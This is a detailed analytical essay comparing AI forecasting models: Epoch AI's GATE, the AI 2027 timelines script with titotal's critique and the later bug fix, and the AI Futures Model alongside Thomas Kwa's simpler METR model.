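According to the documentation, however, the wedge also lowers the true benefits of research. In the two-year example, suppose investment returns 3 but the planner believes it returns 1.5, so invests 17 units. Output in the second year is then 150 in the paper's version and 125 in the documentation's.

### What the model predicts

Epoch AI's announcement, also titled *GATE* (2025), reports that investment in computing could exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level at the time. In the model, most of this spending comes before AI produces much value. The economy grows 6% to 60% a year during automation, which is 2 to 20 times the recent average of 3%. Even with modest returns to research, the world can build enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades, or by about 2045. The announcement gives no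 year for full automation. The model assumes that enough computation can automate any task, so the default run can't show automation stopping before every task is automated.

The documentation describes the results as conditional forecasts, not Epoch AI's own predictions, and the broad patterns as more reliable than the numbers. It also states that the model's predictions are probably poor near and after full automation. For example, training falls to zero once AI can do every human task, because the model includes no tasks beyond those.

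With the default settings, GATE's planner spends 20% of world output on AI in the first year, or nearly $20 trillion, which the announcement calls unrealistic. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* gives $25 trillion as the optimal investment for 2025. GATE's inputs put actual spending on chips and AI research at about $305 billion a year, roughly 1/80 of that $25 trillion.

*AI and explosive growth redux* treats this gap as a sign that the world could be underinvesting in AI. That is possible, but the planner in the basic model is also certain about automation and assumes that AI can replace people in physical work without robots. The article also says that Epoch AI now expects explosive growth in a wider range of scenarios. It acknowledges that the model surely misses some bottlenecks, but warns that adding more of them to "tame" the model could force it to produce a desired result.

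Even the broad pattern of heavy early investment in GATE depends partly on the use of optimization, because a planner who foresees AI's profits will spend before they arrive. In a model with preset spending rules, the same pattern would appear only if the modeler had written it into those rules.

### When a failed solution looks like a finding

A small change to the two-year example shows how the solver could mislead a reader. Suppose the first 20 units of AI investment return nothing, and each unit after that returns 6. The best plan is to invest 52 units, which leaves 48 to consume in the first year and 290 in the second.

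Now suppose the solver starts with a guess of 5 units. Investing slightly more would waste output, and investing slightly less would raise consumption, so the solver cuts investment to zero and stops. It has found a local optimum, a plan that is better than any similar plan but not the best overall. Someone reading the output could wrongly conclude that AI isn't worth investing in, although a starting guess of 25 would have led the solver to the right answer.

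GATE could have a similar problem, because more training has no effect on automation until it reaches the threshold. Erdil and colleagues left a drafting note in the paper's appendix suggesting that they explain any steps taken to avoid local optima, but no explanation follows.

The paper describes two automatic checks elsewhere. One solves the problem again with a much simpler plan, such as one set of choices for all the years before automation and another for partial automation. If the simple plan gives higher welfare, the full solution must be wrong. In the two-year example, comparing investments of 0 and 50 would expose the mistake. The other check replaces the welfare formula at high consumption with one that flattens out less, solves the model again, and scores the new plan with the original formula. A plan that passes both checks is better than these alternatives, but it may still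 not be the best one.

The playground usually shows an error message if the solver can't reach an answer. This check would not catch the problem in the two-year example, where the solver reaches a wrong answer.

In an earlier version of its documentation, Epoch AI warned that optimization errors can make predictions unreliable for some inputs. It advised readers to be especially careful with unintuitive results and suggested changing the inputs slightly to see whether the results change a lot. This check can catch a solver that returns very different plans for nearly identical inputs. It would miss the failure in the two-year example, because the solver still goes to zero when the return changes from 6 to 6.1.

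The test can also raise a false alarm. As the return in the example rises past about 3.3, the best investment truly jumps from 0 to 45 units. A reader who sees such a jump needs to compare the welfare of the two plans, not just their investment. Readers also have less reason to test wrong results that look plausible. The current documentation keeps the general warning but no longer suggests the test.

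### What outsiders could check

Epoch AI has published the code for its earlier Direct Approach model on GitHub. The GATE paper and announcement direct readers only to the playground, so the solver's code is apparently not public. Playground users can't try a different starting guess or a finer time step.

A programmer could rebuild the model from the published equations, but would have to choose between conflicting versions. The most important conflict concerns the returns to research, which the documentation lists among the inputs that matter most. The documentation gives returns of 5.2 for hardware and 1.25 for software, but the values in the paper's formulas imply only 1.8 and 0.44. The paper reduced one exponent by about two-thirds to convert from researchers to dollars, but calculated the other from the unreduced value.

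Returns for software are above 1 in the documentation and below 1 in the paper. According to the documentation, returns above 1 lead to runaway growth, while returns below 1 mean that progress slows even as investment rises. After each doubling of software efficiency, maintaining the same rate of progress takes 1.74 times as much spending with the documentation's figure and almost five times as much with the paper's.

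The formula for the R&D wedge is wrong in both documents because it doesn't divide the benefit of an extra dollar of research by the wedge. Taken literally, the default wedge of 8 makes extra research look about six times more rewarding, the opposite of the intended effect. The code may well be correct, but outsiders can't confirm this without seeing it.

Other discrepancies are easier to resolve:

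| Item | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on software improvement | 10,000-fold in the paper's table | 100,000-fold in the paper's text |
| Initial spending on software research | $5 billion in the paper's table | $10 billion in a heading |
| Share of investment lost to adjustment costs when spending on ordinary capital equals the existing stock | about 70% in both documents | 27% from the formula |
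| Planner's beliefs after AI passes a 50% limit, if the other limits had probabilities of 30% and 20% | 60% and 40% from the paper's formula | 55% and 45% in the documentation |

The paper's other calculations use $5 billion. The 70% is probably the share of investment that survives rather than the share lost. The 60% and 40% follow from the rules of probability.

Golub's review concentrated on the economics and the writing. It praised the model's treatment of hardware and software and recommended publication, but Golub thought a single fixed number could not describe how people and AI work together. An AI that starts out assisting experienced workers might later supervise or replace them, which could change many of the model's predictions. Golub also wanted the paper to examine taxes and subsidies, and noted that companies could be doing too much AI research, not too little, if they ignore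 its dangers.

The paper responds to some of these criticisms. It acknowledges that the relationship between human and AI labor is probably too complex for one fixed number to capture, and cites an article that Golub had recommended. It also defends describing AI as "labor accumulation", which Golub found unhelpful because the economy accumulates chips and algorithms rather than workers. The paper still explains the solver in an appendix, although Golub had asked for an explanation in the main text.

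Ryan Greenblatt, who also reviewed the paper, spent about three hours on it and skipped or skimmed some sections. Greenblatt thought GATE was better than earlier models at showing how profits from automation could pay for more chip factories.

Golub also found the playground's curves too jagged and suggested smoothing them, as long as Epoch AI disclosed it. But jagged curves may mean that the solver stopped too early or that the grid of tasks is too coarse. Users have no access to the code, so smoothing would remove one of their few clues that a solution had failed.

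## The AI 2027 timelines forecast: a short Python script and a line-by-line critique

Anyone can read and run the program behind the AI 2027 timelines forecast, whereas the code for GATE's solver is apparently private. AI 2027 is a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project released it in April 2025 with several supporting forecasts. One of these, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland, Jurkovic and FutureSearch, 2025), estimated when an AI company would first have a superhuman coder.

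The AI 2027 timelines forecast defines a superhuman coder as an AI that does the coding for AI research 30 times as fast as an AI company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies as it has research engineers, using 5% of its computing budget. The AI doesn't need to be good at choosing which experiments to run.

Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic each entered their own inputs, as did professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch. Their median dates were:

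| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon extension | August 2027 | 2027 | |
| Benchmarks and gaps | December 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| Adjusted for factors outside both models | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

Most of these medians are later than 2027. That is consistent with Lifland and colleagues calling 2027 one of the most likely single years, because the most likely year comes before the median in a distribution with a long tail of late dates.

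### Two ways to extend a trend

Both methods use the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organization that tests AI capabilities. An AI's 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes people. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes. METR found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but about every 3.5 months since 2024. Lifland and Jurkovic settled on a doubling time of 4.5 months.

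The time horizon extension method counts the doublings that remain before AI reaches the time horizon of a superhuman coder. Jurkovic put that horizon at 1.5 months and Lifland at 10 years. Lifland thought six months would be enough for real work, but he raised the figure because METR's tasks are tidier than real ones and the people METR timed were not always experts. The figures are in working time, with 2,000 hours to a year, so 10 years is 20,000 hours, or 16.3 doublings from 15 minutes.

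The program draws most inputs from lognormal distributions, which are bell curves on a logarithmic scale. The median of a lognormal is the geometric mean of the two ends of its range. Lifland's range for the required horizon runs from one month to 1,200 years (14,400 months), so the median is √(1 × 14,400) = 120 months, or 10 years. The write-up gives the doubling time a median of 4.5 months, but its range of 2.5 to 9 months implies 4.7.

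The benchmarks-and-gaps method, which Lifland preferred, starts with RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering problems from METR. Each forecaster estimates when AI will match the best people on RE-Bench, then how many months of progress at the 2024 pace it would take to get from that AI to a superhuman coder.

| Remaining gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
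| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague goals, with no tests to check the work | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians, in months | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The program draws the gaps with a correlation of 0.7, so if one is large the others tend to be large too. Only the first gap comes from a calculation inside the program. The rest are judgments the forecasters made elsewhere, sometimes quite informally. For the gap on vague goals, Lifland asked o3-mini, an OpenAI model, to multiply three ranges, and it returned 0.8 to 45 months. That answer is correct if the second range is 2 to 20, as Lifland's reasoning implies. The range in the text is 2 to 10, which would give about 0.7 to 27 months and a median of four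 months instead of six.

### The daily loop

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the blogger titotal put the program at about 300 lines and noted that the write-up contains almost no equations. The public code repository, Jurkovic and Lifland's *AI 2027 Timelines and Takeoff Simulations*, has one script for each method, and each script saves its charts in a folder. Jurkovic and Lifland invite readers to enter their own inputs in a settings file.

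For every draw, the script first works out how much progress a superhuman coder requires, in months at the 2024 pace. It then moves forward one day at a time, adding AI R&D uplift, which is how many times faster AI research goes because of help from AI. With Lifland's median inputs, the uplift to software research is

v = 1.1 × (8.5 / 1.1)^f

Here f is the fraction of the required progress that AI has made so far. Uplift, v, starts at 1.1 and reaches 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. The forecasters attributed half of AI progress to software and half to computing power, which uplift doesn't affect, so each calendar day adds (v + 1)/2 days of progress at the 2024 pace. That is 1.05 days at the start, two at the halfway point and almost five at the end. The script also slows the growth of computing power and of the human workforce in the late 2020s, when companies may no longer be able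 to raise their spending so quickly.

Adding uplift took one line of arithmetic, and the effect is large. In the time horizon extension method, uplift roughly halves the wait. In benchmarks and gaps, titotal found that removing uplift delays Lifland's median by four years. Another person who ran the code got March 2031, a delay of a little over two years. The two may have removed uplift in different ways.

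### A time horizon that becomes infinite

The forecasters were unsure whether the doubling time would stay constant. It does in 45% of Lifland's draws. In another 45%, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and in the remaining 10%, each takes 10% more. The script selects one of these three cases before it adds any uplift.

Suppose the first doubling takes T₀ months and each later one takes a fraction a less time. Then n doublings take

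t = T₀ + T₀(1 − a) + … + T₀(1 − a)ⁿ⁻¹ = T₀ (1 − (1 − a)ⁿ) / a

As n grows, (1 − a)ⁿ shrinks toward zero, so t can never exceed T₀/a. With T₀ at 4.5 months and a at 0.1, this limit is 45 months. The AI's time horizon doubles infinitely many times by then, so it becomes infinite around the end of 2028.

The starting point therefore has little effect. The table shows how long it takes to reach 10 work-years, before uplift, from the actual horizon of 15 minutes and from an absurdly short one of 15 nanoseconds.

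| Each doubling takes | From 15 minutes | From 15 nanoseconds |
|---|---|---|
| The same time | 73 months | 234 months |
| 10% less time | 37 months | 45 months |
| 10% more time | 168 months | about 6,400 months |

In the second row, a starting horizon 60 billion times shorter adds only eight months. A Reddit user found this by running the code with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

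A forecast arguably doesn't need to cover a world in which AI can only do 15-nanosecond tasks. Lifland wrote in a later note that anyone who lowers the starting horizon that far should also lower the probability of this curve. The blogger Zvi made a similar defense in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, but agreed that the test had exposed a problem.

The same insensitivity affects realistic inputs, though. Lifland's range for the required horizon runs from one month to 1,200 years. With a constant doubling time, that range corresponds to waits of 42 to 104 months. With shrinking doubling times, which apply in nearly half of the draws, the waits are 28 to 41 months, so one of the most uncertain inputs can move the date by only about a year.

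The program could easily have concealed this from its authors, because it calculates the months from the number of doublings. Whatever number goes in, an ordinary-looking answer below 45 comes out. Solving the same formula for the horizon, H, at time t makes the problem obvious:

H = H₀ / (1 − t/45)^6.58

The formula divides by zero at 45 months. Beyond that, it raises a negative number to a fractional power, and when titotal calculated the horizon for 2030, the result was a complex number. A spreadsheet with one row per doubling would probably also have made a modeler suspicious, since the 17th doubling takes 25 days and the 52nd takes 15 hours.

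### What titotal found

Titotal, a computational physicist, published the critique in June 2025 after reading both the write-up and the code. Lifland checked it for factual errors before publication.

The first complaint was that a, the 10% by which each doubling is shorter than the last, was a single number with no stated justification, while most other inputs had distributions. Before uplift, reaching 10 work-years takes 51 months if a is 5%, 37 if it is 10% and 28 if it is 15%. Python would have allowed a distribution here too. A modified copy of the settings file that another critic, Peter Johnson, posted contains a range for this kind of speedup, labeled "UNUSED". Lifland recalled testing uncertainty about a and seeing little difference.

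Titotal also thought there was only weak evidence that each doubling would take less time than the last. Lifland and Jurkovic had pointed to the faster trend since 2024, and had argued that someone who can do a one-month task has most of the skills for a two-month task. Titotal replied that the recent speedup could be a temporary boost or a new constant rate, and that AI systems have far fewer examples of long projects to learn from. Zvi found the argument about skills more convincing than Titotal did. He argued that a person who can sustain a project for a year has solved most of what makes a ten-year project hard, apart from aging and changing priorities, which wouldn't affect an AI.

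METR's data can't settle this, because there were only 11 data points and titotal fitted two curves to them almost equally well. One was the forecast's own type of curve, with *a* = 8.4%, whose horizon becomes infinite after 4.6 years. The other also grows faster than an exponential, but its horizon is only a few months by 2030.

Titotal made an arithmetic error. If each doubling is 10% easier than the last, going from one to two months should be about 37% easier than going from one to two days, because there are 4.3 doublings between a working day and a working month. Titotal gives 60%, which is close to the 63% of the difficulty that remains.

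The write-up of the benchmarks and gaps method fits an S-shaped curve to past RE-Bench scores and predicts that AI will match the best people in 2026. Titotal searched the code and found no trace of this fit. The simulation instead takes the date from ranges that the forecasters typed into the settings file. Lifland's range is September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's is August 2025 to November 2026. Lifland said that the fit had "informed" these ranges.

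The write-up gives the ranges for this input in a table in the RE-Bench section, although a later summary table omits them. Titotal first wrote that the authors had left the input out of the write-up and called the omission a falsehood, but later corrected the article and apologized. Titotal still maintained that the write-up gave the impression that the simulation used the fit. That seems fair, because although a careful reader could have noticed that the fit and the table disagreed, only the code shows which one the simulation uses.

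A chart on the AI 2027 website caused a more serious problem. It showed time horizons rising along a smooth curve that the code had not produced. According to the caption, each doubling gets 15% easier, but the simulation used 10%. The chart also plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15 and left out the two earliest models in METR's data, whose scores fit the curve less well. Scott Alexander, one of the AI 2027 authors, had called a version of the chart "AI 2027's prediction", and Kokotajlo had compared new models with it.

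Kokotajlo later explained that the 15% was a rough way to include uplift without running the full model, because drawing a real simulated path would have been "annoying" and taken more time. This was partly because the script reports arrival dates and doesn't convert them into a path of time horizons. After titotal complained, Lifland wrote code to plot simulated runs that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, and agreed that the published curve did not represent them.

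Finally, titotal ran the uplift formula backward to check whether it gave sensible values for the recent past. With Jurkovic's inputs, the formula implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, but Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools made software progress only 3% to 30% faster. Titotal concluded that the formula was unjustified and suspected that the authors had not noticed it could give an uplift below 1, which would mean that AI had once slowed research down.

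### The authors' reply

Lifland replied in a comment for himself and Kokotajlo, and they paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding the mistakes. They apologized for the chart and withdrew one argument for shrinking doubling times, that companies now release their models sooner after training. As titotal had shown, earlier releases would, if anything, make the true trend slower. They also agreed that the method might be better without RE-Bench, which was partly left over from a version that predated METR's time horizon data. This part of the model's structure came from the order in which evidence arrived, not from the use of Python.

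They accepted that some labels were confusing. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders* (April 2025) labels one option for the doubling time "exponential", but the loop adds uplift to all three options, so growth is faster than exponential even in that case. A December 2025 edit makes this clear.

They held their position on the main question, arguing that people need forecasts of advanced AI now and that no data can settle the most important inputs, so any forecast has to rely partly on judgment. When a model is published, critics can at least see those judgments and attack them. Leaving out a factor because it is hard to measure is also a judgment, and often a worse one. They thought theirs was the least bad model available and challenged critics to build a better one.

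They also defended particular choices. Titotal had shown that fitting the RE-Bench curve without assuming a maximum score makes AI scores level off almost immediately, at about 0.5. Lifland replied that this made no sense, because METR's reference solutions score 1.0. The argument for shrinking doublings is strongest for very long tasks, since going from 100 to 1,000 years seems much easier than going from one day to 10. Even without shrinking doublings, the rest of the model gives more than a 10% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027.

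This is a reasonable defense of the claim that 2027 was possible, since that claim doesn't require much precision, but a weaker defense of the medians. One reader objected that experienced forecasters' intuitions are a different kind of evidence from an extrapolated trend, and that the presentation had not clearly separated the two. Lifland mostly agreed, but maintained that METR's data gave the forecast some real support.

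Titotal also calculated that, at the median settings, the horizon grows from 1,000 to 10,000 work-years in about five weeks. New data, computing power and researchers can't explain such a jump that quickly, and the model adds the help from AI separately. Kokotajlo and Lifland's example of 100 and 1,000 years supports some acceleration at long horizons, but not this rate.

### The revised version

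Lifland had already revised both methods when titotal's critique appeared. He dated the new version May 2025 and credited Peter Johnson with suggesting or inspiring all of the changes. The update appeared on the site only in June, without an announcement, so most of the critique is about the original version.

| Change | Time horizon extension | Benchmarks and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Software research gets harder as it progresses | 13 months later | 8 months later |
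| Doublings can start to shrink later on | 5 months later | 1 month earlier |
| Uncertainty about software's share of progress | 3 months later | 2 months later |
| Software's share raised from 50% to 55% | 1 month earlier | 3 months earlier |
| New forecast of workforce growth | no change | 4 months later |
| New forecast of computing power | no change | 2 months later |
| Uncertainty about a | 1 month later | 1 month later |
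| Whole revision | 18 months later | 15 months later |

The effects don't add up exactly, because Lifland estimated each one from 5,000 random runs. The medians moved to February 2029 and March 2030. Adding uncertainty about *a* made almost no difference to the median, because high and low draws largely cancel, but changing the value of *a* makes a large difference, so both titotal's complaint and Lifland's recollection were partly right.

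In the original, shrinking either began immediately or never happened. In the revision, it begins immediately in 25% of runs and at some longer horizon in most of the others, so about 90% of runs eventually include it. Titotal saw no reason for a delayed start, but it follows from Lifland's view that the argument applies mainly to long tasks. The delay also reduces the influence of the starting horizon. Once shrinking begins, a limit like the original 45-month one still applies, but it starts later and has a different length.

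Lifland and Kokotajlo did not at first expect the critique to move their overall median significantly, but Lifland later added that it might. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* conceded that the original had "a few outright errors". Fixing every issue titotal and Johnson had raised moved Lifland's time horizon median from August 2027 to November 2029.

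The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) records that Lifland moved his median for artificial general intelligence from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, partly because of the corrections. Kokotajlo had moved his from 2027 to 2028 that February, mainly because he found the benchmarks and gaps argument convincing. The model therefore influenced the forecasters' views as well as illustrating them. In December 2025, the group replaced it with a new model whose dates for automating coding were about three to five years later than the old model's.

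### The bug behind the failed backcast

That same month, Lifland and colleagues added a note to the write-up about a bug in the uplift formula. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so only the excess over 1 should grow exponentially, but the code applied exponential growth to the entire value.

As coded: v = 1.1 × (8.5 / 1.1)^f

As intended: v = 1 + 0.1 × (7.5 / 0.1)^f

| Progress made | Uplift as coded | Uplift as intended |
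|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 25% | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| 75% | 5.1 | 3.5 |
| 100% | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Both versions give the correct values at the start and end, so checking the two inputs would not reveal the mistake. Between those points, the code overstates how much AI speeds up progress. At the median settings with shrinking doublings, a superhuman coder requires about 41 months of progress, including four months to make it cheap and fast enough. The loop covers this in 21 months as coded and 27 as intended. With a constant doubling time, the figures are about 40 and 50 months. Lifland and colleagues put the effect on the model's median at about nine months.

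The revised version seems to have kept the bug. Its time horizon median was February 2029, and the date after all the corrections is exactly nine months later.

The bug also explains titotal's backcast. The coded formula makes uplift fall toward zero further into the past, when it was meant to fall toward 1. With Jurkovic's inputs, the intended formula implies that software progress was about 9% faster in 2025 than in 2022, which is within Jurkovic's estimate of 3% to 30%. Titotal had noticed the problem in the backcast and copied out the faulty formula six months before the authors announced the bug, but took it for a bad assumption. A commenter on the critique proposed keeping human progress constant and letting only the AI part grow exponentially, which is what the authors had meant to do.

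Comparing the code with the write-up would not have exposed the error, because in both, the rate of progress rises exponentially from its starting value to its final value. A footnote about uplift never being lower than 1 was a clue, but only the authors knew which formula they had intended.

### Which faults came from the loop

Of these faults, only the interpolation bug arose inside the daily loop. The script replaced each day's uplift with the next and printed only a date, so the intermediate values never appeared in the output. A spreadsheet could contain the same mistake, but it would show each month's uplift in a row of cells, and an uplift of 3 at the halfway point might have looked too high.

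The original model also left out diminishing returns. It assumed that if AI made software research twice as productive, software would improve twice as fast forever. The forecasters later wrote that they had not realized they were assuming this. The revision follows Davidson's model, in which each doubling of total research brings the same improvement.

Suppose total research has been doubling every year, and AI then permanently doubles the amount done per day. Over the next four years, the total doubles almost five times instead of four. The original script would have counted the equivalent of eight doublings. Davidson's simulation is also a loop and includes diminishing returns, so the tool did not make them hard to add. The omission more likely came from the choice of unit. The timelines forecast expressed the remaining distance in months at the 2024 pace, so dividing it by a speed seemed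 natural, but that calculation leaves out how hard the research has become.

The loop may also have contributed by making acceleration so easy to add. The original time horizon method has two sources of acceleration, shrinking doubling times and uplift, and the script multiplies their effects. Johnson argued that the forecast counted the same evidence twice, because it also used METR's recent speedup as evidence for shrinking doubling times when early uplift could explain it. Lifland considered the two effects separate, and the script runs without error in either case.

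### What readers could find without the code

Readers could find some of the faults in the published text, such as the caption giving 15% where the write-up gave 10%. They could also derive the 45-month limit from one sentence about doublings and some school algebra, although the Reddit user who discovered the effect did so by running the program. They needed the code to confirm that the simulation ignored the RE-Bench fit, that none of the code had drawn the chart, and that uplift followed the formula titotal copied. Titotal also noticed that the script seemed to start from the computer's current date, which would make the same inputs give different forecasts on different days.

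Readers with access to the code could still miss the problems. *The practical value of flawed models* describes another reader who looked briefly at the simulation. That reader distrusted the shrinking doubling times and set their probability to about zero, but missed how strange the curve was and many of the other issues.

Making the code public was not enough to attract scrutiny. Titotal had planned to ignore the forecast and wait for it to fail, and critiqued it only after a video about AI 2027 got millions of views. The economist Tyler Cowen took the critique as proof that such work needs traditional peer review. Zvi answered that the critique was peer review, and that it was working. Titotal documented the problems with the chart and the RE-Bench fit within about two months, but the interpolation bug was in a 300-line public program for eight months before its authors announced it.

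## The AI Futures Model and METR's eight-parameter alternative

The AI 2027 forecasts used separate programs for timelines and takeoff. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced them with a single simulation with 33 parameters. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) introduced the simulation and a website where readers can change the inputs. Two months later, Thomas Kwa of METR published a Python notebook that forecasts the automation of AI research with only eight parameters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* describes the notebook, which took about 15 hours to build and write up.

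### One simulation in three stages

The larger simulation follows a leading AI company as AI takes over its research. In the first stage, AI learns to do all of the company's coding, which makes it an "automated coder". In the second, AI catches up with people in research taste, the skill of setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. When its taste matches the best human researcher's, the company has a "superhuman AI researcher" and no longer needs human researchers. In the third stage, AI improves itself until it matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and then becomes superintelligent.

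The same equations apply in all three stages. The central one gives the growth of software efficiency, S:

dS/dt = T × X × S^(1−β)

T is the average research taste of whoever is choosing the experiments, and X is how quickly the company can run them. A larger β means that research gets harder more quickly as software improves. Better software and more training computation raise effective compute. As effective compute rises, AI can do more of the coding, which raises X, and its research taste improves, which raises T.

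X depends on both coding labor and computing power for experiments, combined in a CES function with ρ at about −0.15, so a shortage of either limits progress. The model also takes roughly the square root of coding labor, so 100 times as many coders get the work done only about ten times as fast.

The model's assumption about research taste is that the best researcher in a thousand gets 3.7 times as much value from an experiment as the median researcher. If taste follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and AI replaces everyone whose taste is worse than its own, an AI with median taste raises the company's average by only about 12%, but one that matches the best researcher more than triples it. Taste therefore contributes little until late in the second stage, when it starts to contribute a lot.

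Whether progress then speeds up without more chips or better coding depends on two numbers. If each doubling of effective compute brings m doublings of research taste, then each doubling of research speed takes b times as long as the previous one, where

b = 2^(β/m − 1)

With the median values, β = 0.315 and m = 0.248, each doubling takes about 20% longer than the last, so better taste alone doesn't cause runaway growth. It does in the 38% of Monte Carlo runs where b is below 1, meaning each doubling is faster than the last. The earlier AI 2027 takeoff model had b at about 0.7, and b is that low or lower in 17% of the new runs.

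The model also needs an estimate of how much effective compute an automated coder requires. The December version gets this by extrapolating METR's time horizons to the length that each forecaster thinks an automated coder needs, whereas Cotra and Davidson started from the human brain.

### Where five years came from

With Lifland's inputs at their medians, the old time horizon script reached a superhuman coder in January 2027. The new simulation reaches one in December 2031. The authors divided the difference into four parts:

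| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding | about 2 years |
| New parameter estimates | about 1 year |
| Slower growth in the company's computing power and workforce | about 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as people | about 1 year |

The two-year delay comes partly from adding diminishing returns to research and partly from lower estimates of how much AI helps along the way. The bug in the old uplift formula explains about half of the delay from the lower estimates.

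Very little of the five-year delay came from new evidence. The clearest new evidence was that 80% time horizons had grown more slowly than the old inputs implied, which accounts for about 0.6 years. The five-year figure is based on the version of the old script in which doubling times shrink. With constant doubling times, the old date was September 2028 and the delay is a little over three years.

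The old and new models are both Python programs that move forward through time, so the choice of tool can't explain a five-year difference between them. The old script could have included computing power for experiments, but it modeled only labor.

### A website with somebody's estimates already filled in

A diagram on aifuturesmodel.com shows how the parts of the model connect and links to an explanation of each. The site runs each simulation in Python on a remote server because the developers thought JavaScript, which runs in the reader's browser, was poorly suited to the job. Each run takes about a second. One early reader wanted a faster response, but had a more serious problem with the lack of a single page listing all the equations and variables. Many equations were in menus that readers had to open one by one. Kwa felt he understood the model only after talking with two of its developers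 for about an hour.

Readers could still use the site to test the model. One noticed that making time horizons grow more slowly also lengthened takeoff, the period from automated coder to superintelligence, from 2.7 years to more than four. This was unexpected because time horizons are supposed to affect only the first stage. A member of the team then delayed the automated coder to about 2040 in two different ways, and takeoff lasted four years and two months both times. The likely explanation is that computing power grows more slowly by then, so any delay to the automated coder also slows takeoff.

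Most of the 33 values are hard to measure, and the AI Futures Project calls many of them intuitive guesses. The site loads one person's guesses by default, and in January 2026 the group switched to a different person's. The December model's median date for an automated coder was late 2030 with Lifland's inputs and 2029 with Kokotajlo's. Changing the default can therefore move the first date a visitor sees by a year or more, even if the model stays the same.

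Neither forecaster adopted the output unchanged. Lifland moved his median to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of training data. He also moved his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. But he forecast a faster takeoff, raising from 43% to 60% the chance of getting from automated coder to superintelligence within three years. The simulation leaves out AI's effects on chip production and the wider economy, which GATE tries to capture.

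Kokotajlo added one year to the model's dates. He wrote that his intuition still favored an automated coder within five years, but that he was mostly following the model. This is better evidence that a model can change a forecaster's mind than his earlier recollections are, because he recorded the disagreement at the time.

### Two equations and eight assumptions

Kwa's main criticism was that changing one parameter could move the automated coder's arrival from 2028 to 2049. That parameter sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last, much like the 10% that titotal had questioned in the old script. Kokotajlo's own test showed the same weakness on a smaller scale, because switching to constant doubling times moved his date for the automated coder from 2029 to 2034.

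Kwa thought time horizons were too poorly defined to settle this parameter, so his model doesn't use them. It has two equations:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = 1 / (1 + (E / (C × S))^v)

L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power, and S is again software efficiency. f is the fraction of AI research tasks that AI can do, and it reaches one half when effective compute, C × S, equals E. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labor and computing power, and v sets how quickly better AI turns into more automation.

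Suppose AI does 90% of tasks, so f is 0.9. People work only on the remaining 10%, and each of those tasks gets ten times as many people as before. AI does its tasks so fast that they never cause delays, so the labor speedup is 1/(1 − 0.9), or ten. This is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design that the part of a job that can't be sped up limits how much the whole job can be. But research also needs computing power. With α at about 0.21, the middle of Kwa's ranges, a tenfold labor speedup makes software progress only 10^0.21, or about 1.6, times as fast.

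Kwa lists eight assumptions:

| Assumption | Value or range |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | fivefold a year |
| Share of AI research tasks automated in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| Increase in effective compute that takes automation from 50% to 73% | 4.5-fold to 67-fold |
| Labor's share of the returns, α / (α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Total returns, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
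| How fast research gets harder, β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Number of researchers | doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| Computing power | grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then 2-fold in 2030, slowing to 1.25-fold by 2058 |

The program draws the uncertain inputs independently from triangular distributions, whose probability rises linearly to a peak and then falls linearly to zero. These distributions are easy to understand, but they exclude any value outside their range, so no run can have β above 1, for example. The program uses a single fixed path for the growth of computing power. Barnett had criticized Cotra's spreadsheet for doing the same.

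The model is small enough to solve by hand. Setting each range to its midpoint and moving forward half a year at a time gives these results:

| January | Tasks automated | Labor speedup | Computing power, compared with 2026 | Software efficiency, compared with 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 38% | 1.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 2028 | 77% | 4.3 | 7 | 20 |
| 2030 | 94% | 17 | 35 | 310 |
| 2032 | 98% | 55 | 140 | 2,600 |
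| 2033 | 99% | 97 | 270 | 7,000 |

Automation passes 99% in early 2033, close to the published median of late 2032. The note gives the median as mid-2032 in one place, and its upper figure for the gain in software efficiency by 2035 is 10 million in the introduction but 100 million later. Neither inconsistency matters much, since Kwa advises against putting much weight on exact dates.

The feedback loop also has little effect on the date in the hand calculation. If AI never sped up research beyond its January 2026 level, automation would still reach 99% in late 2033, about nine months later. Most of the progress toward automation comes from growth in computing power. This helps explain why labor's share of the returns hardly affected the date in Kwa's sensitivity test. The inputs that mattered most were β and the speed at which better AI leads to automation.

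### What the short model leaves out

| | AI Futures Model | Kwa's model |
|---|---|---|
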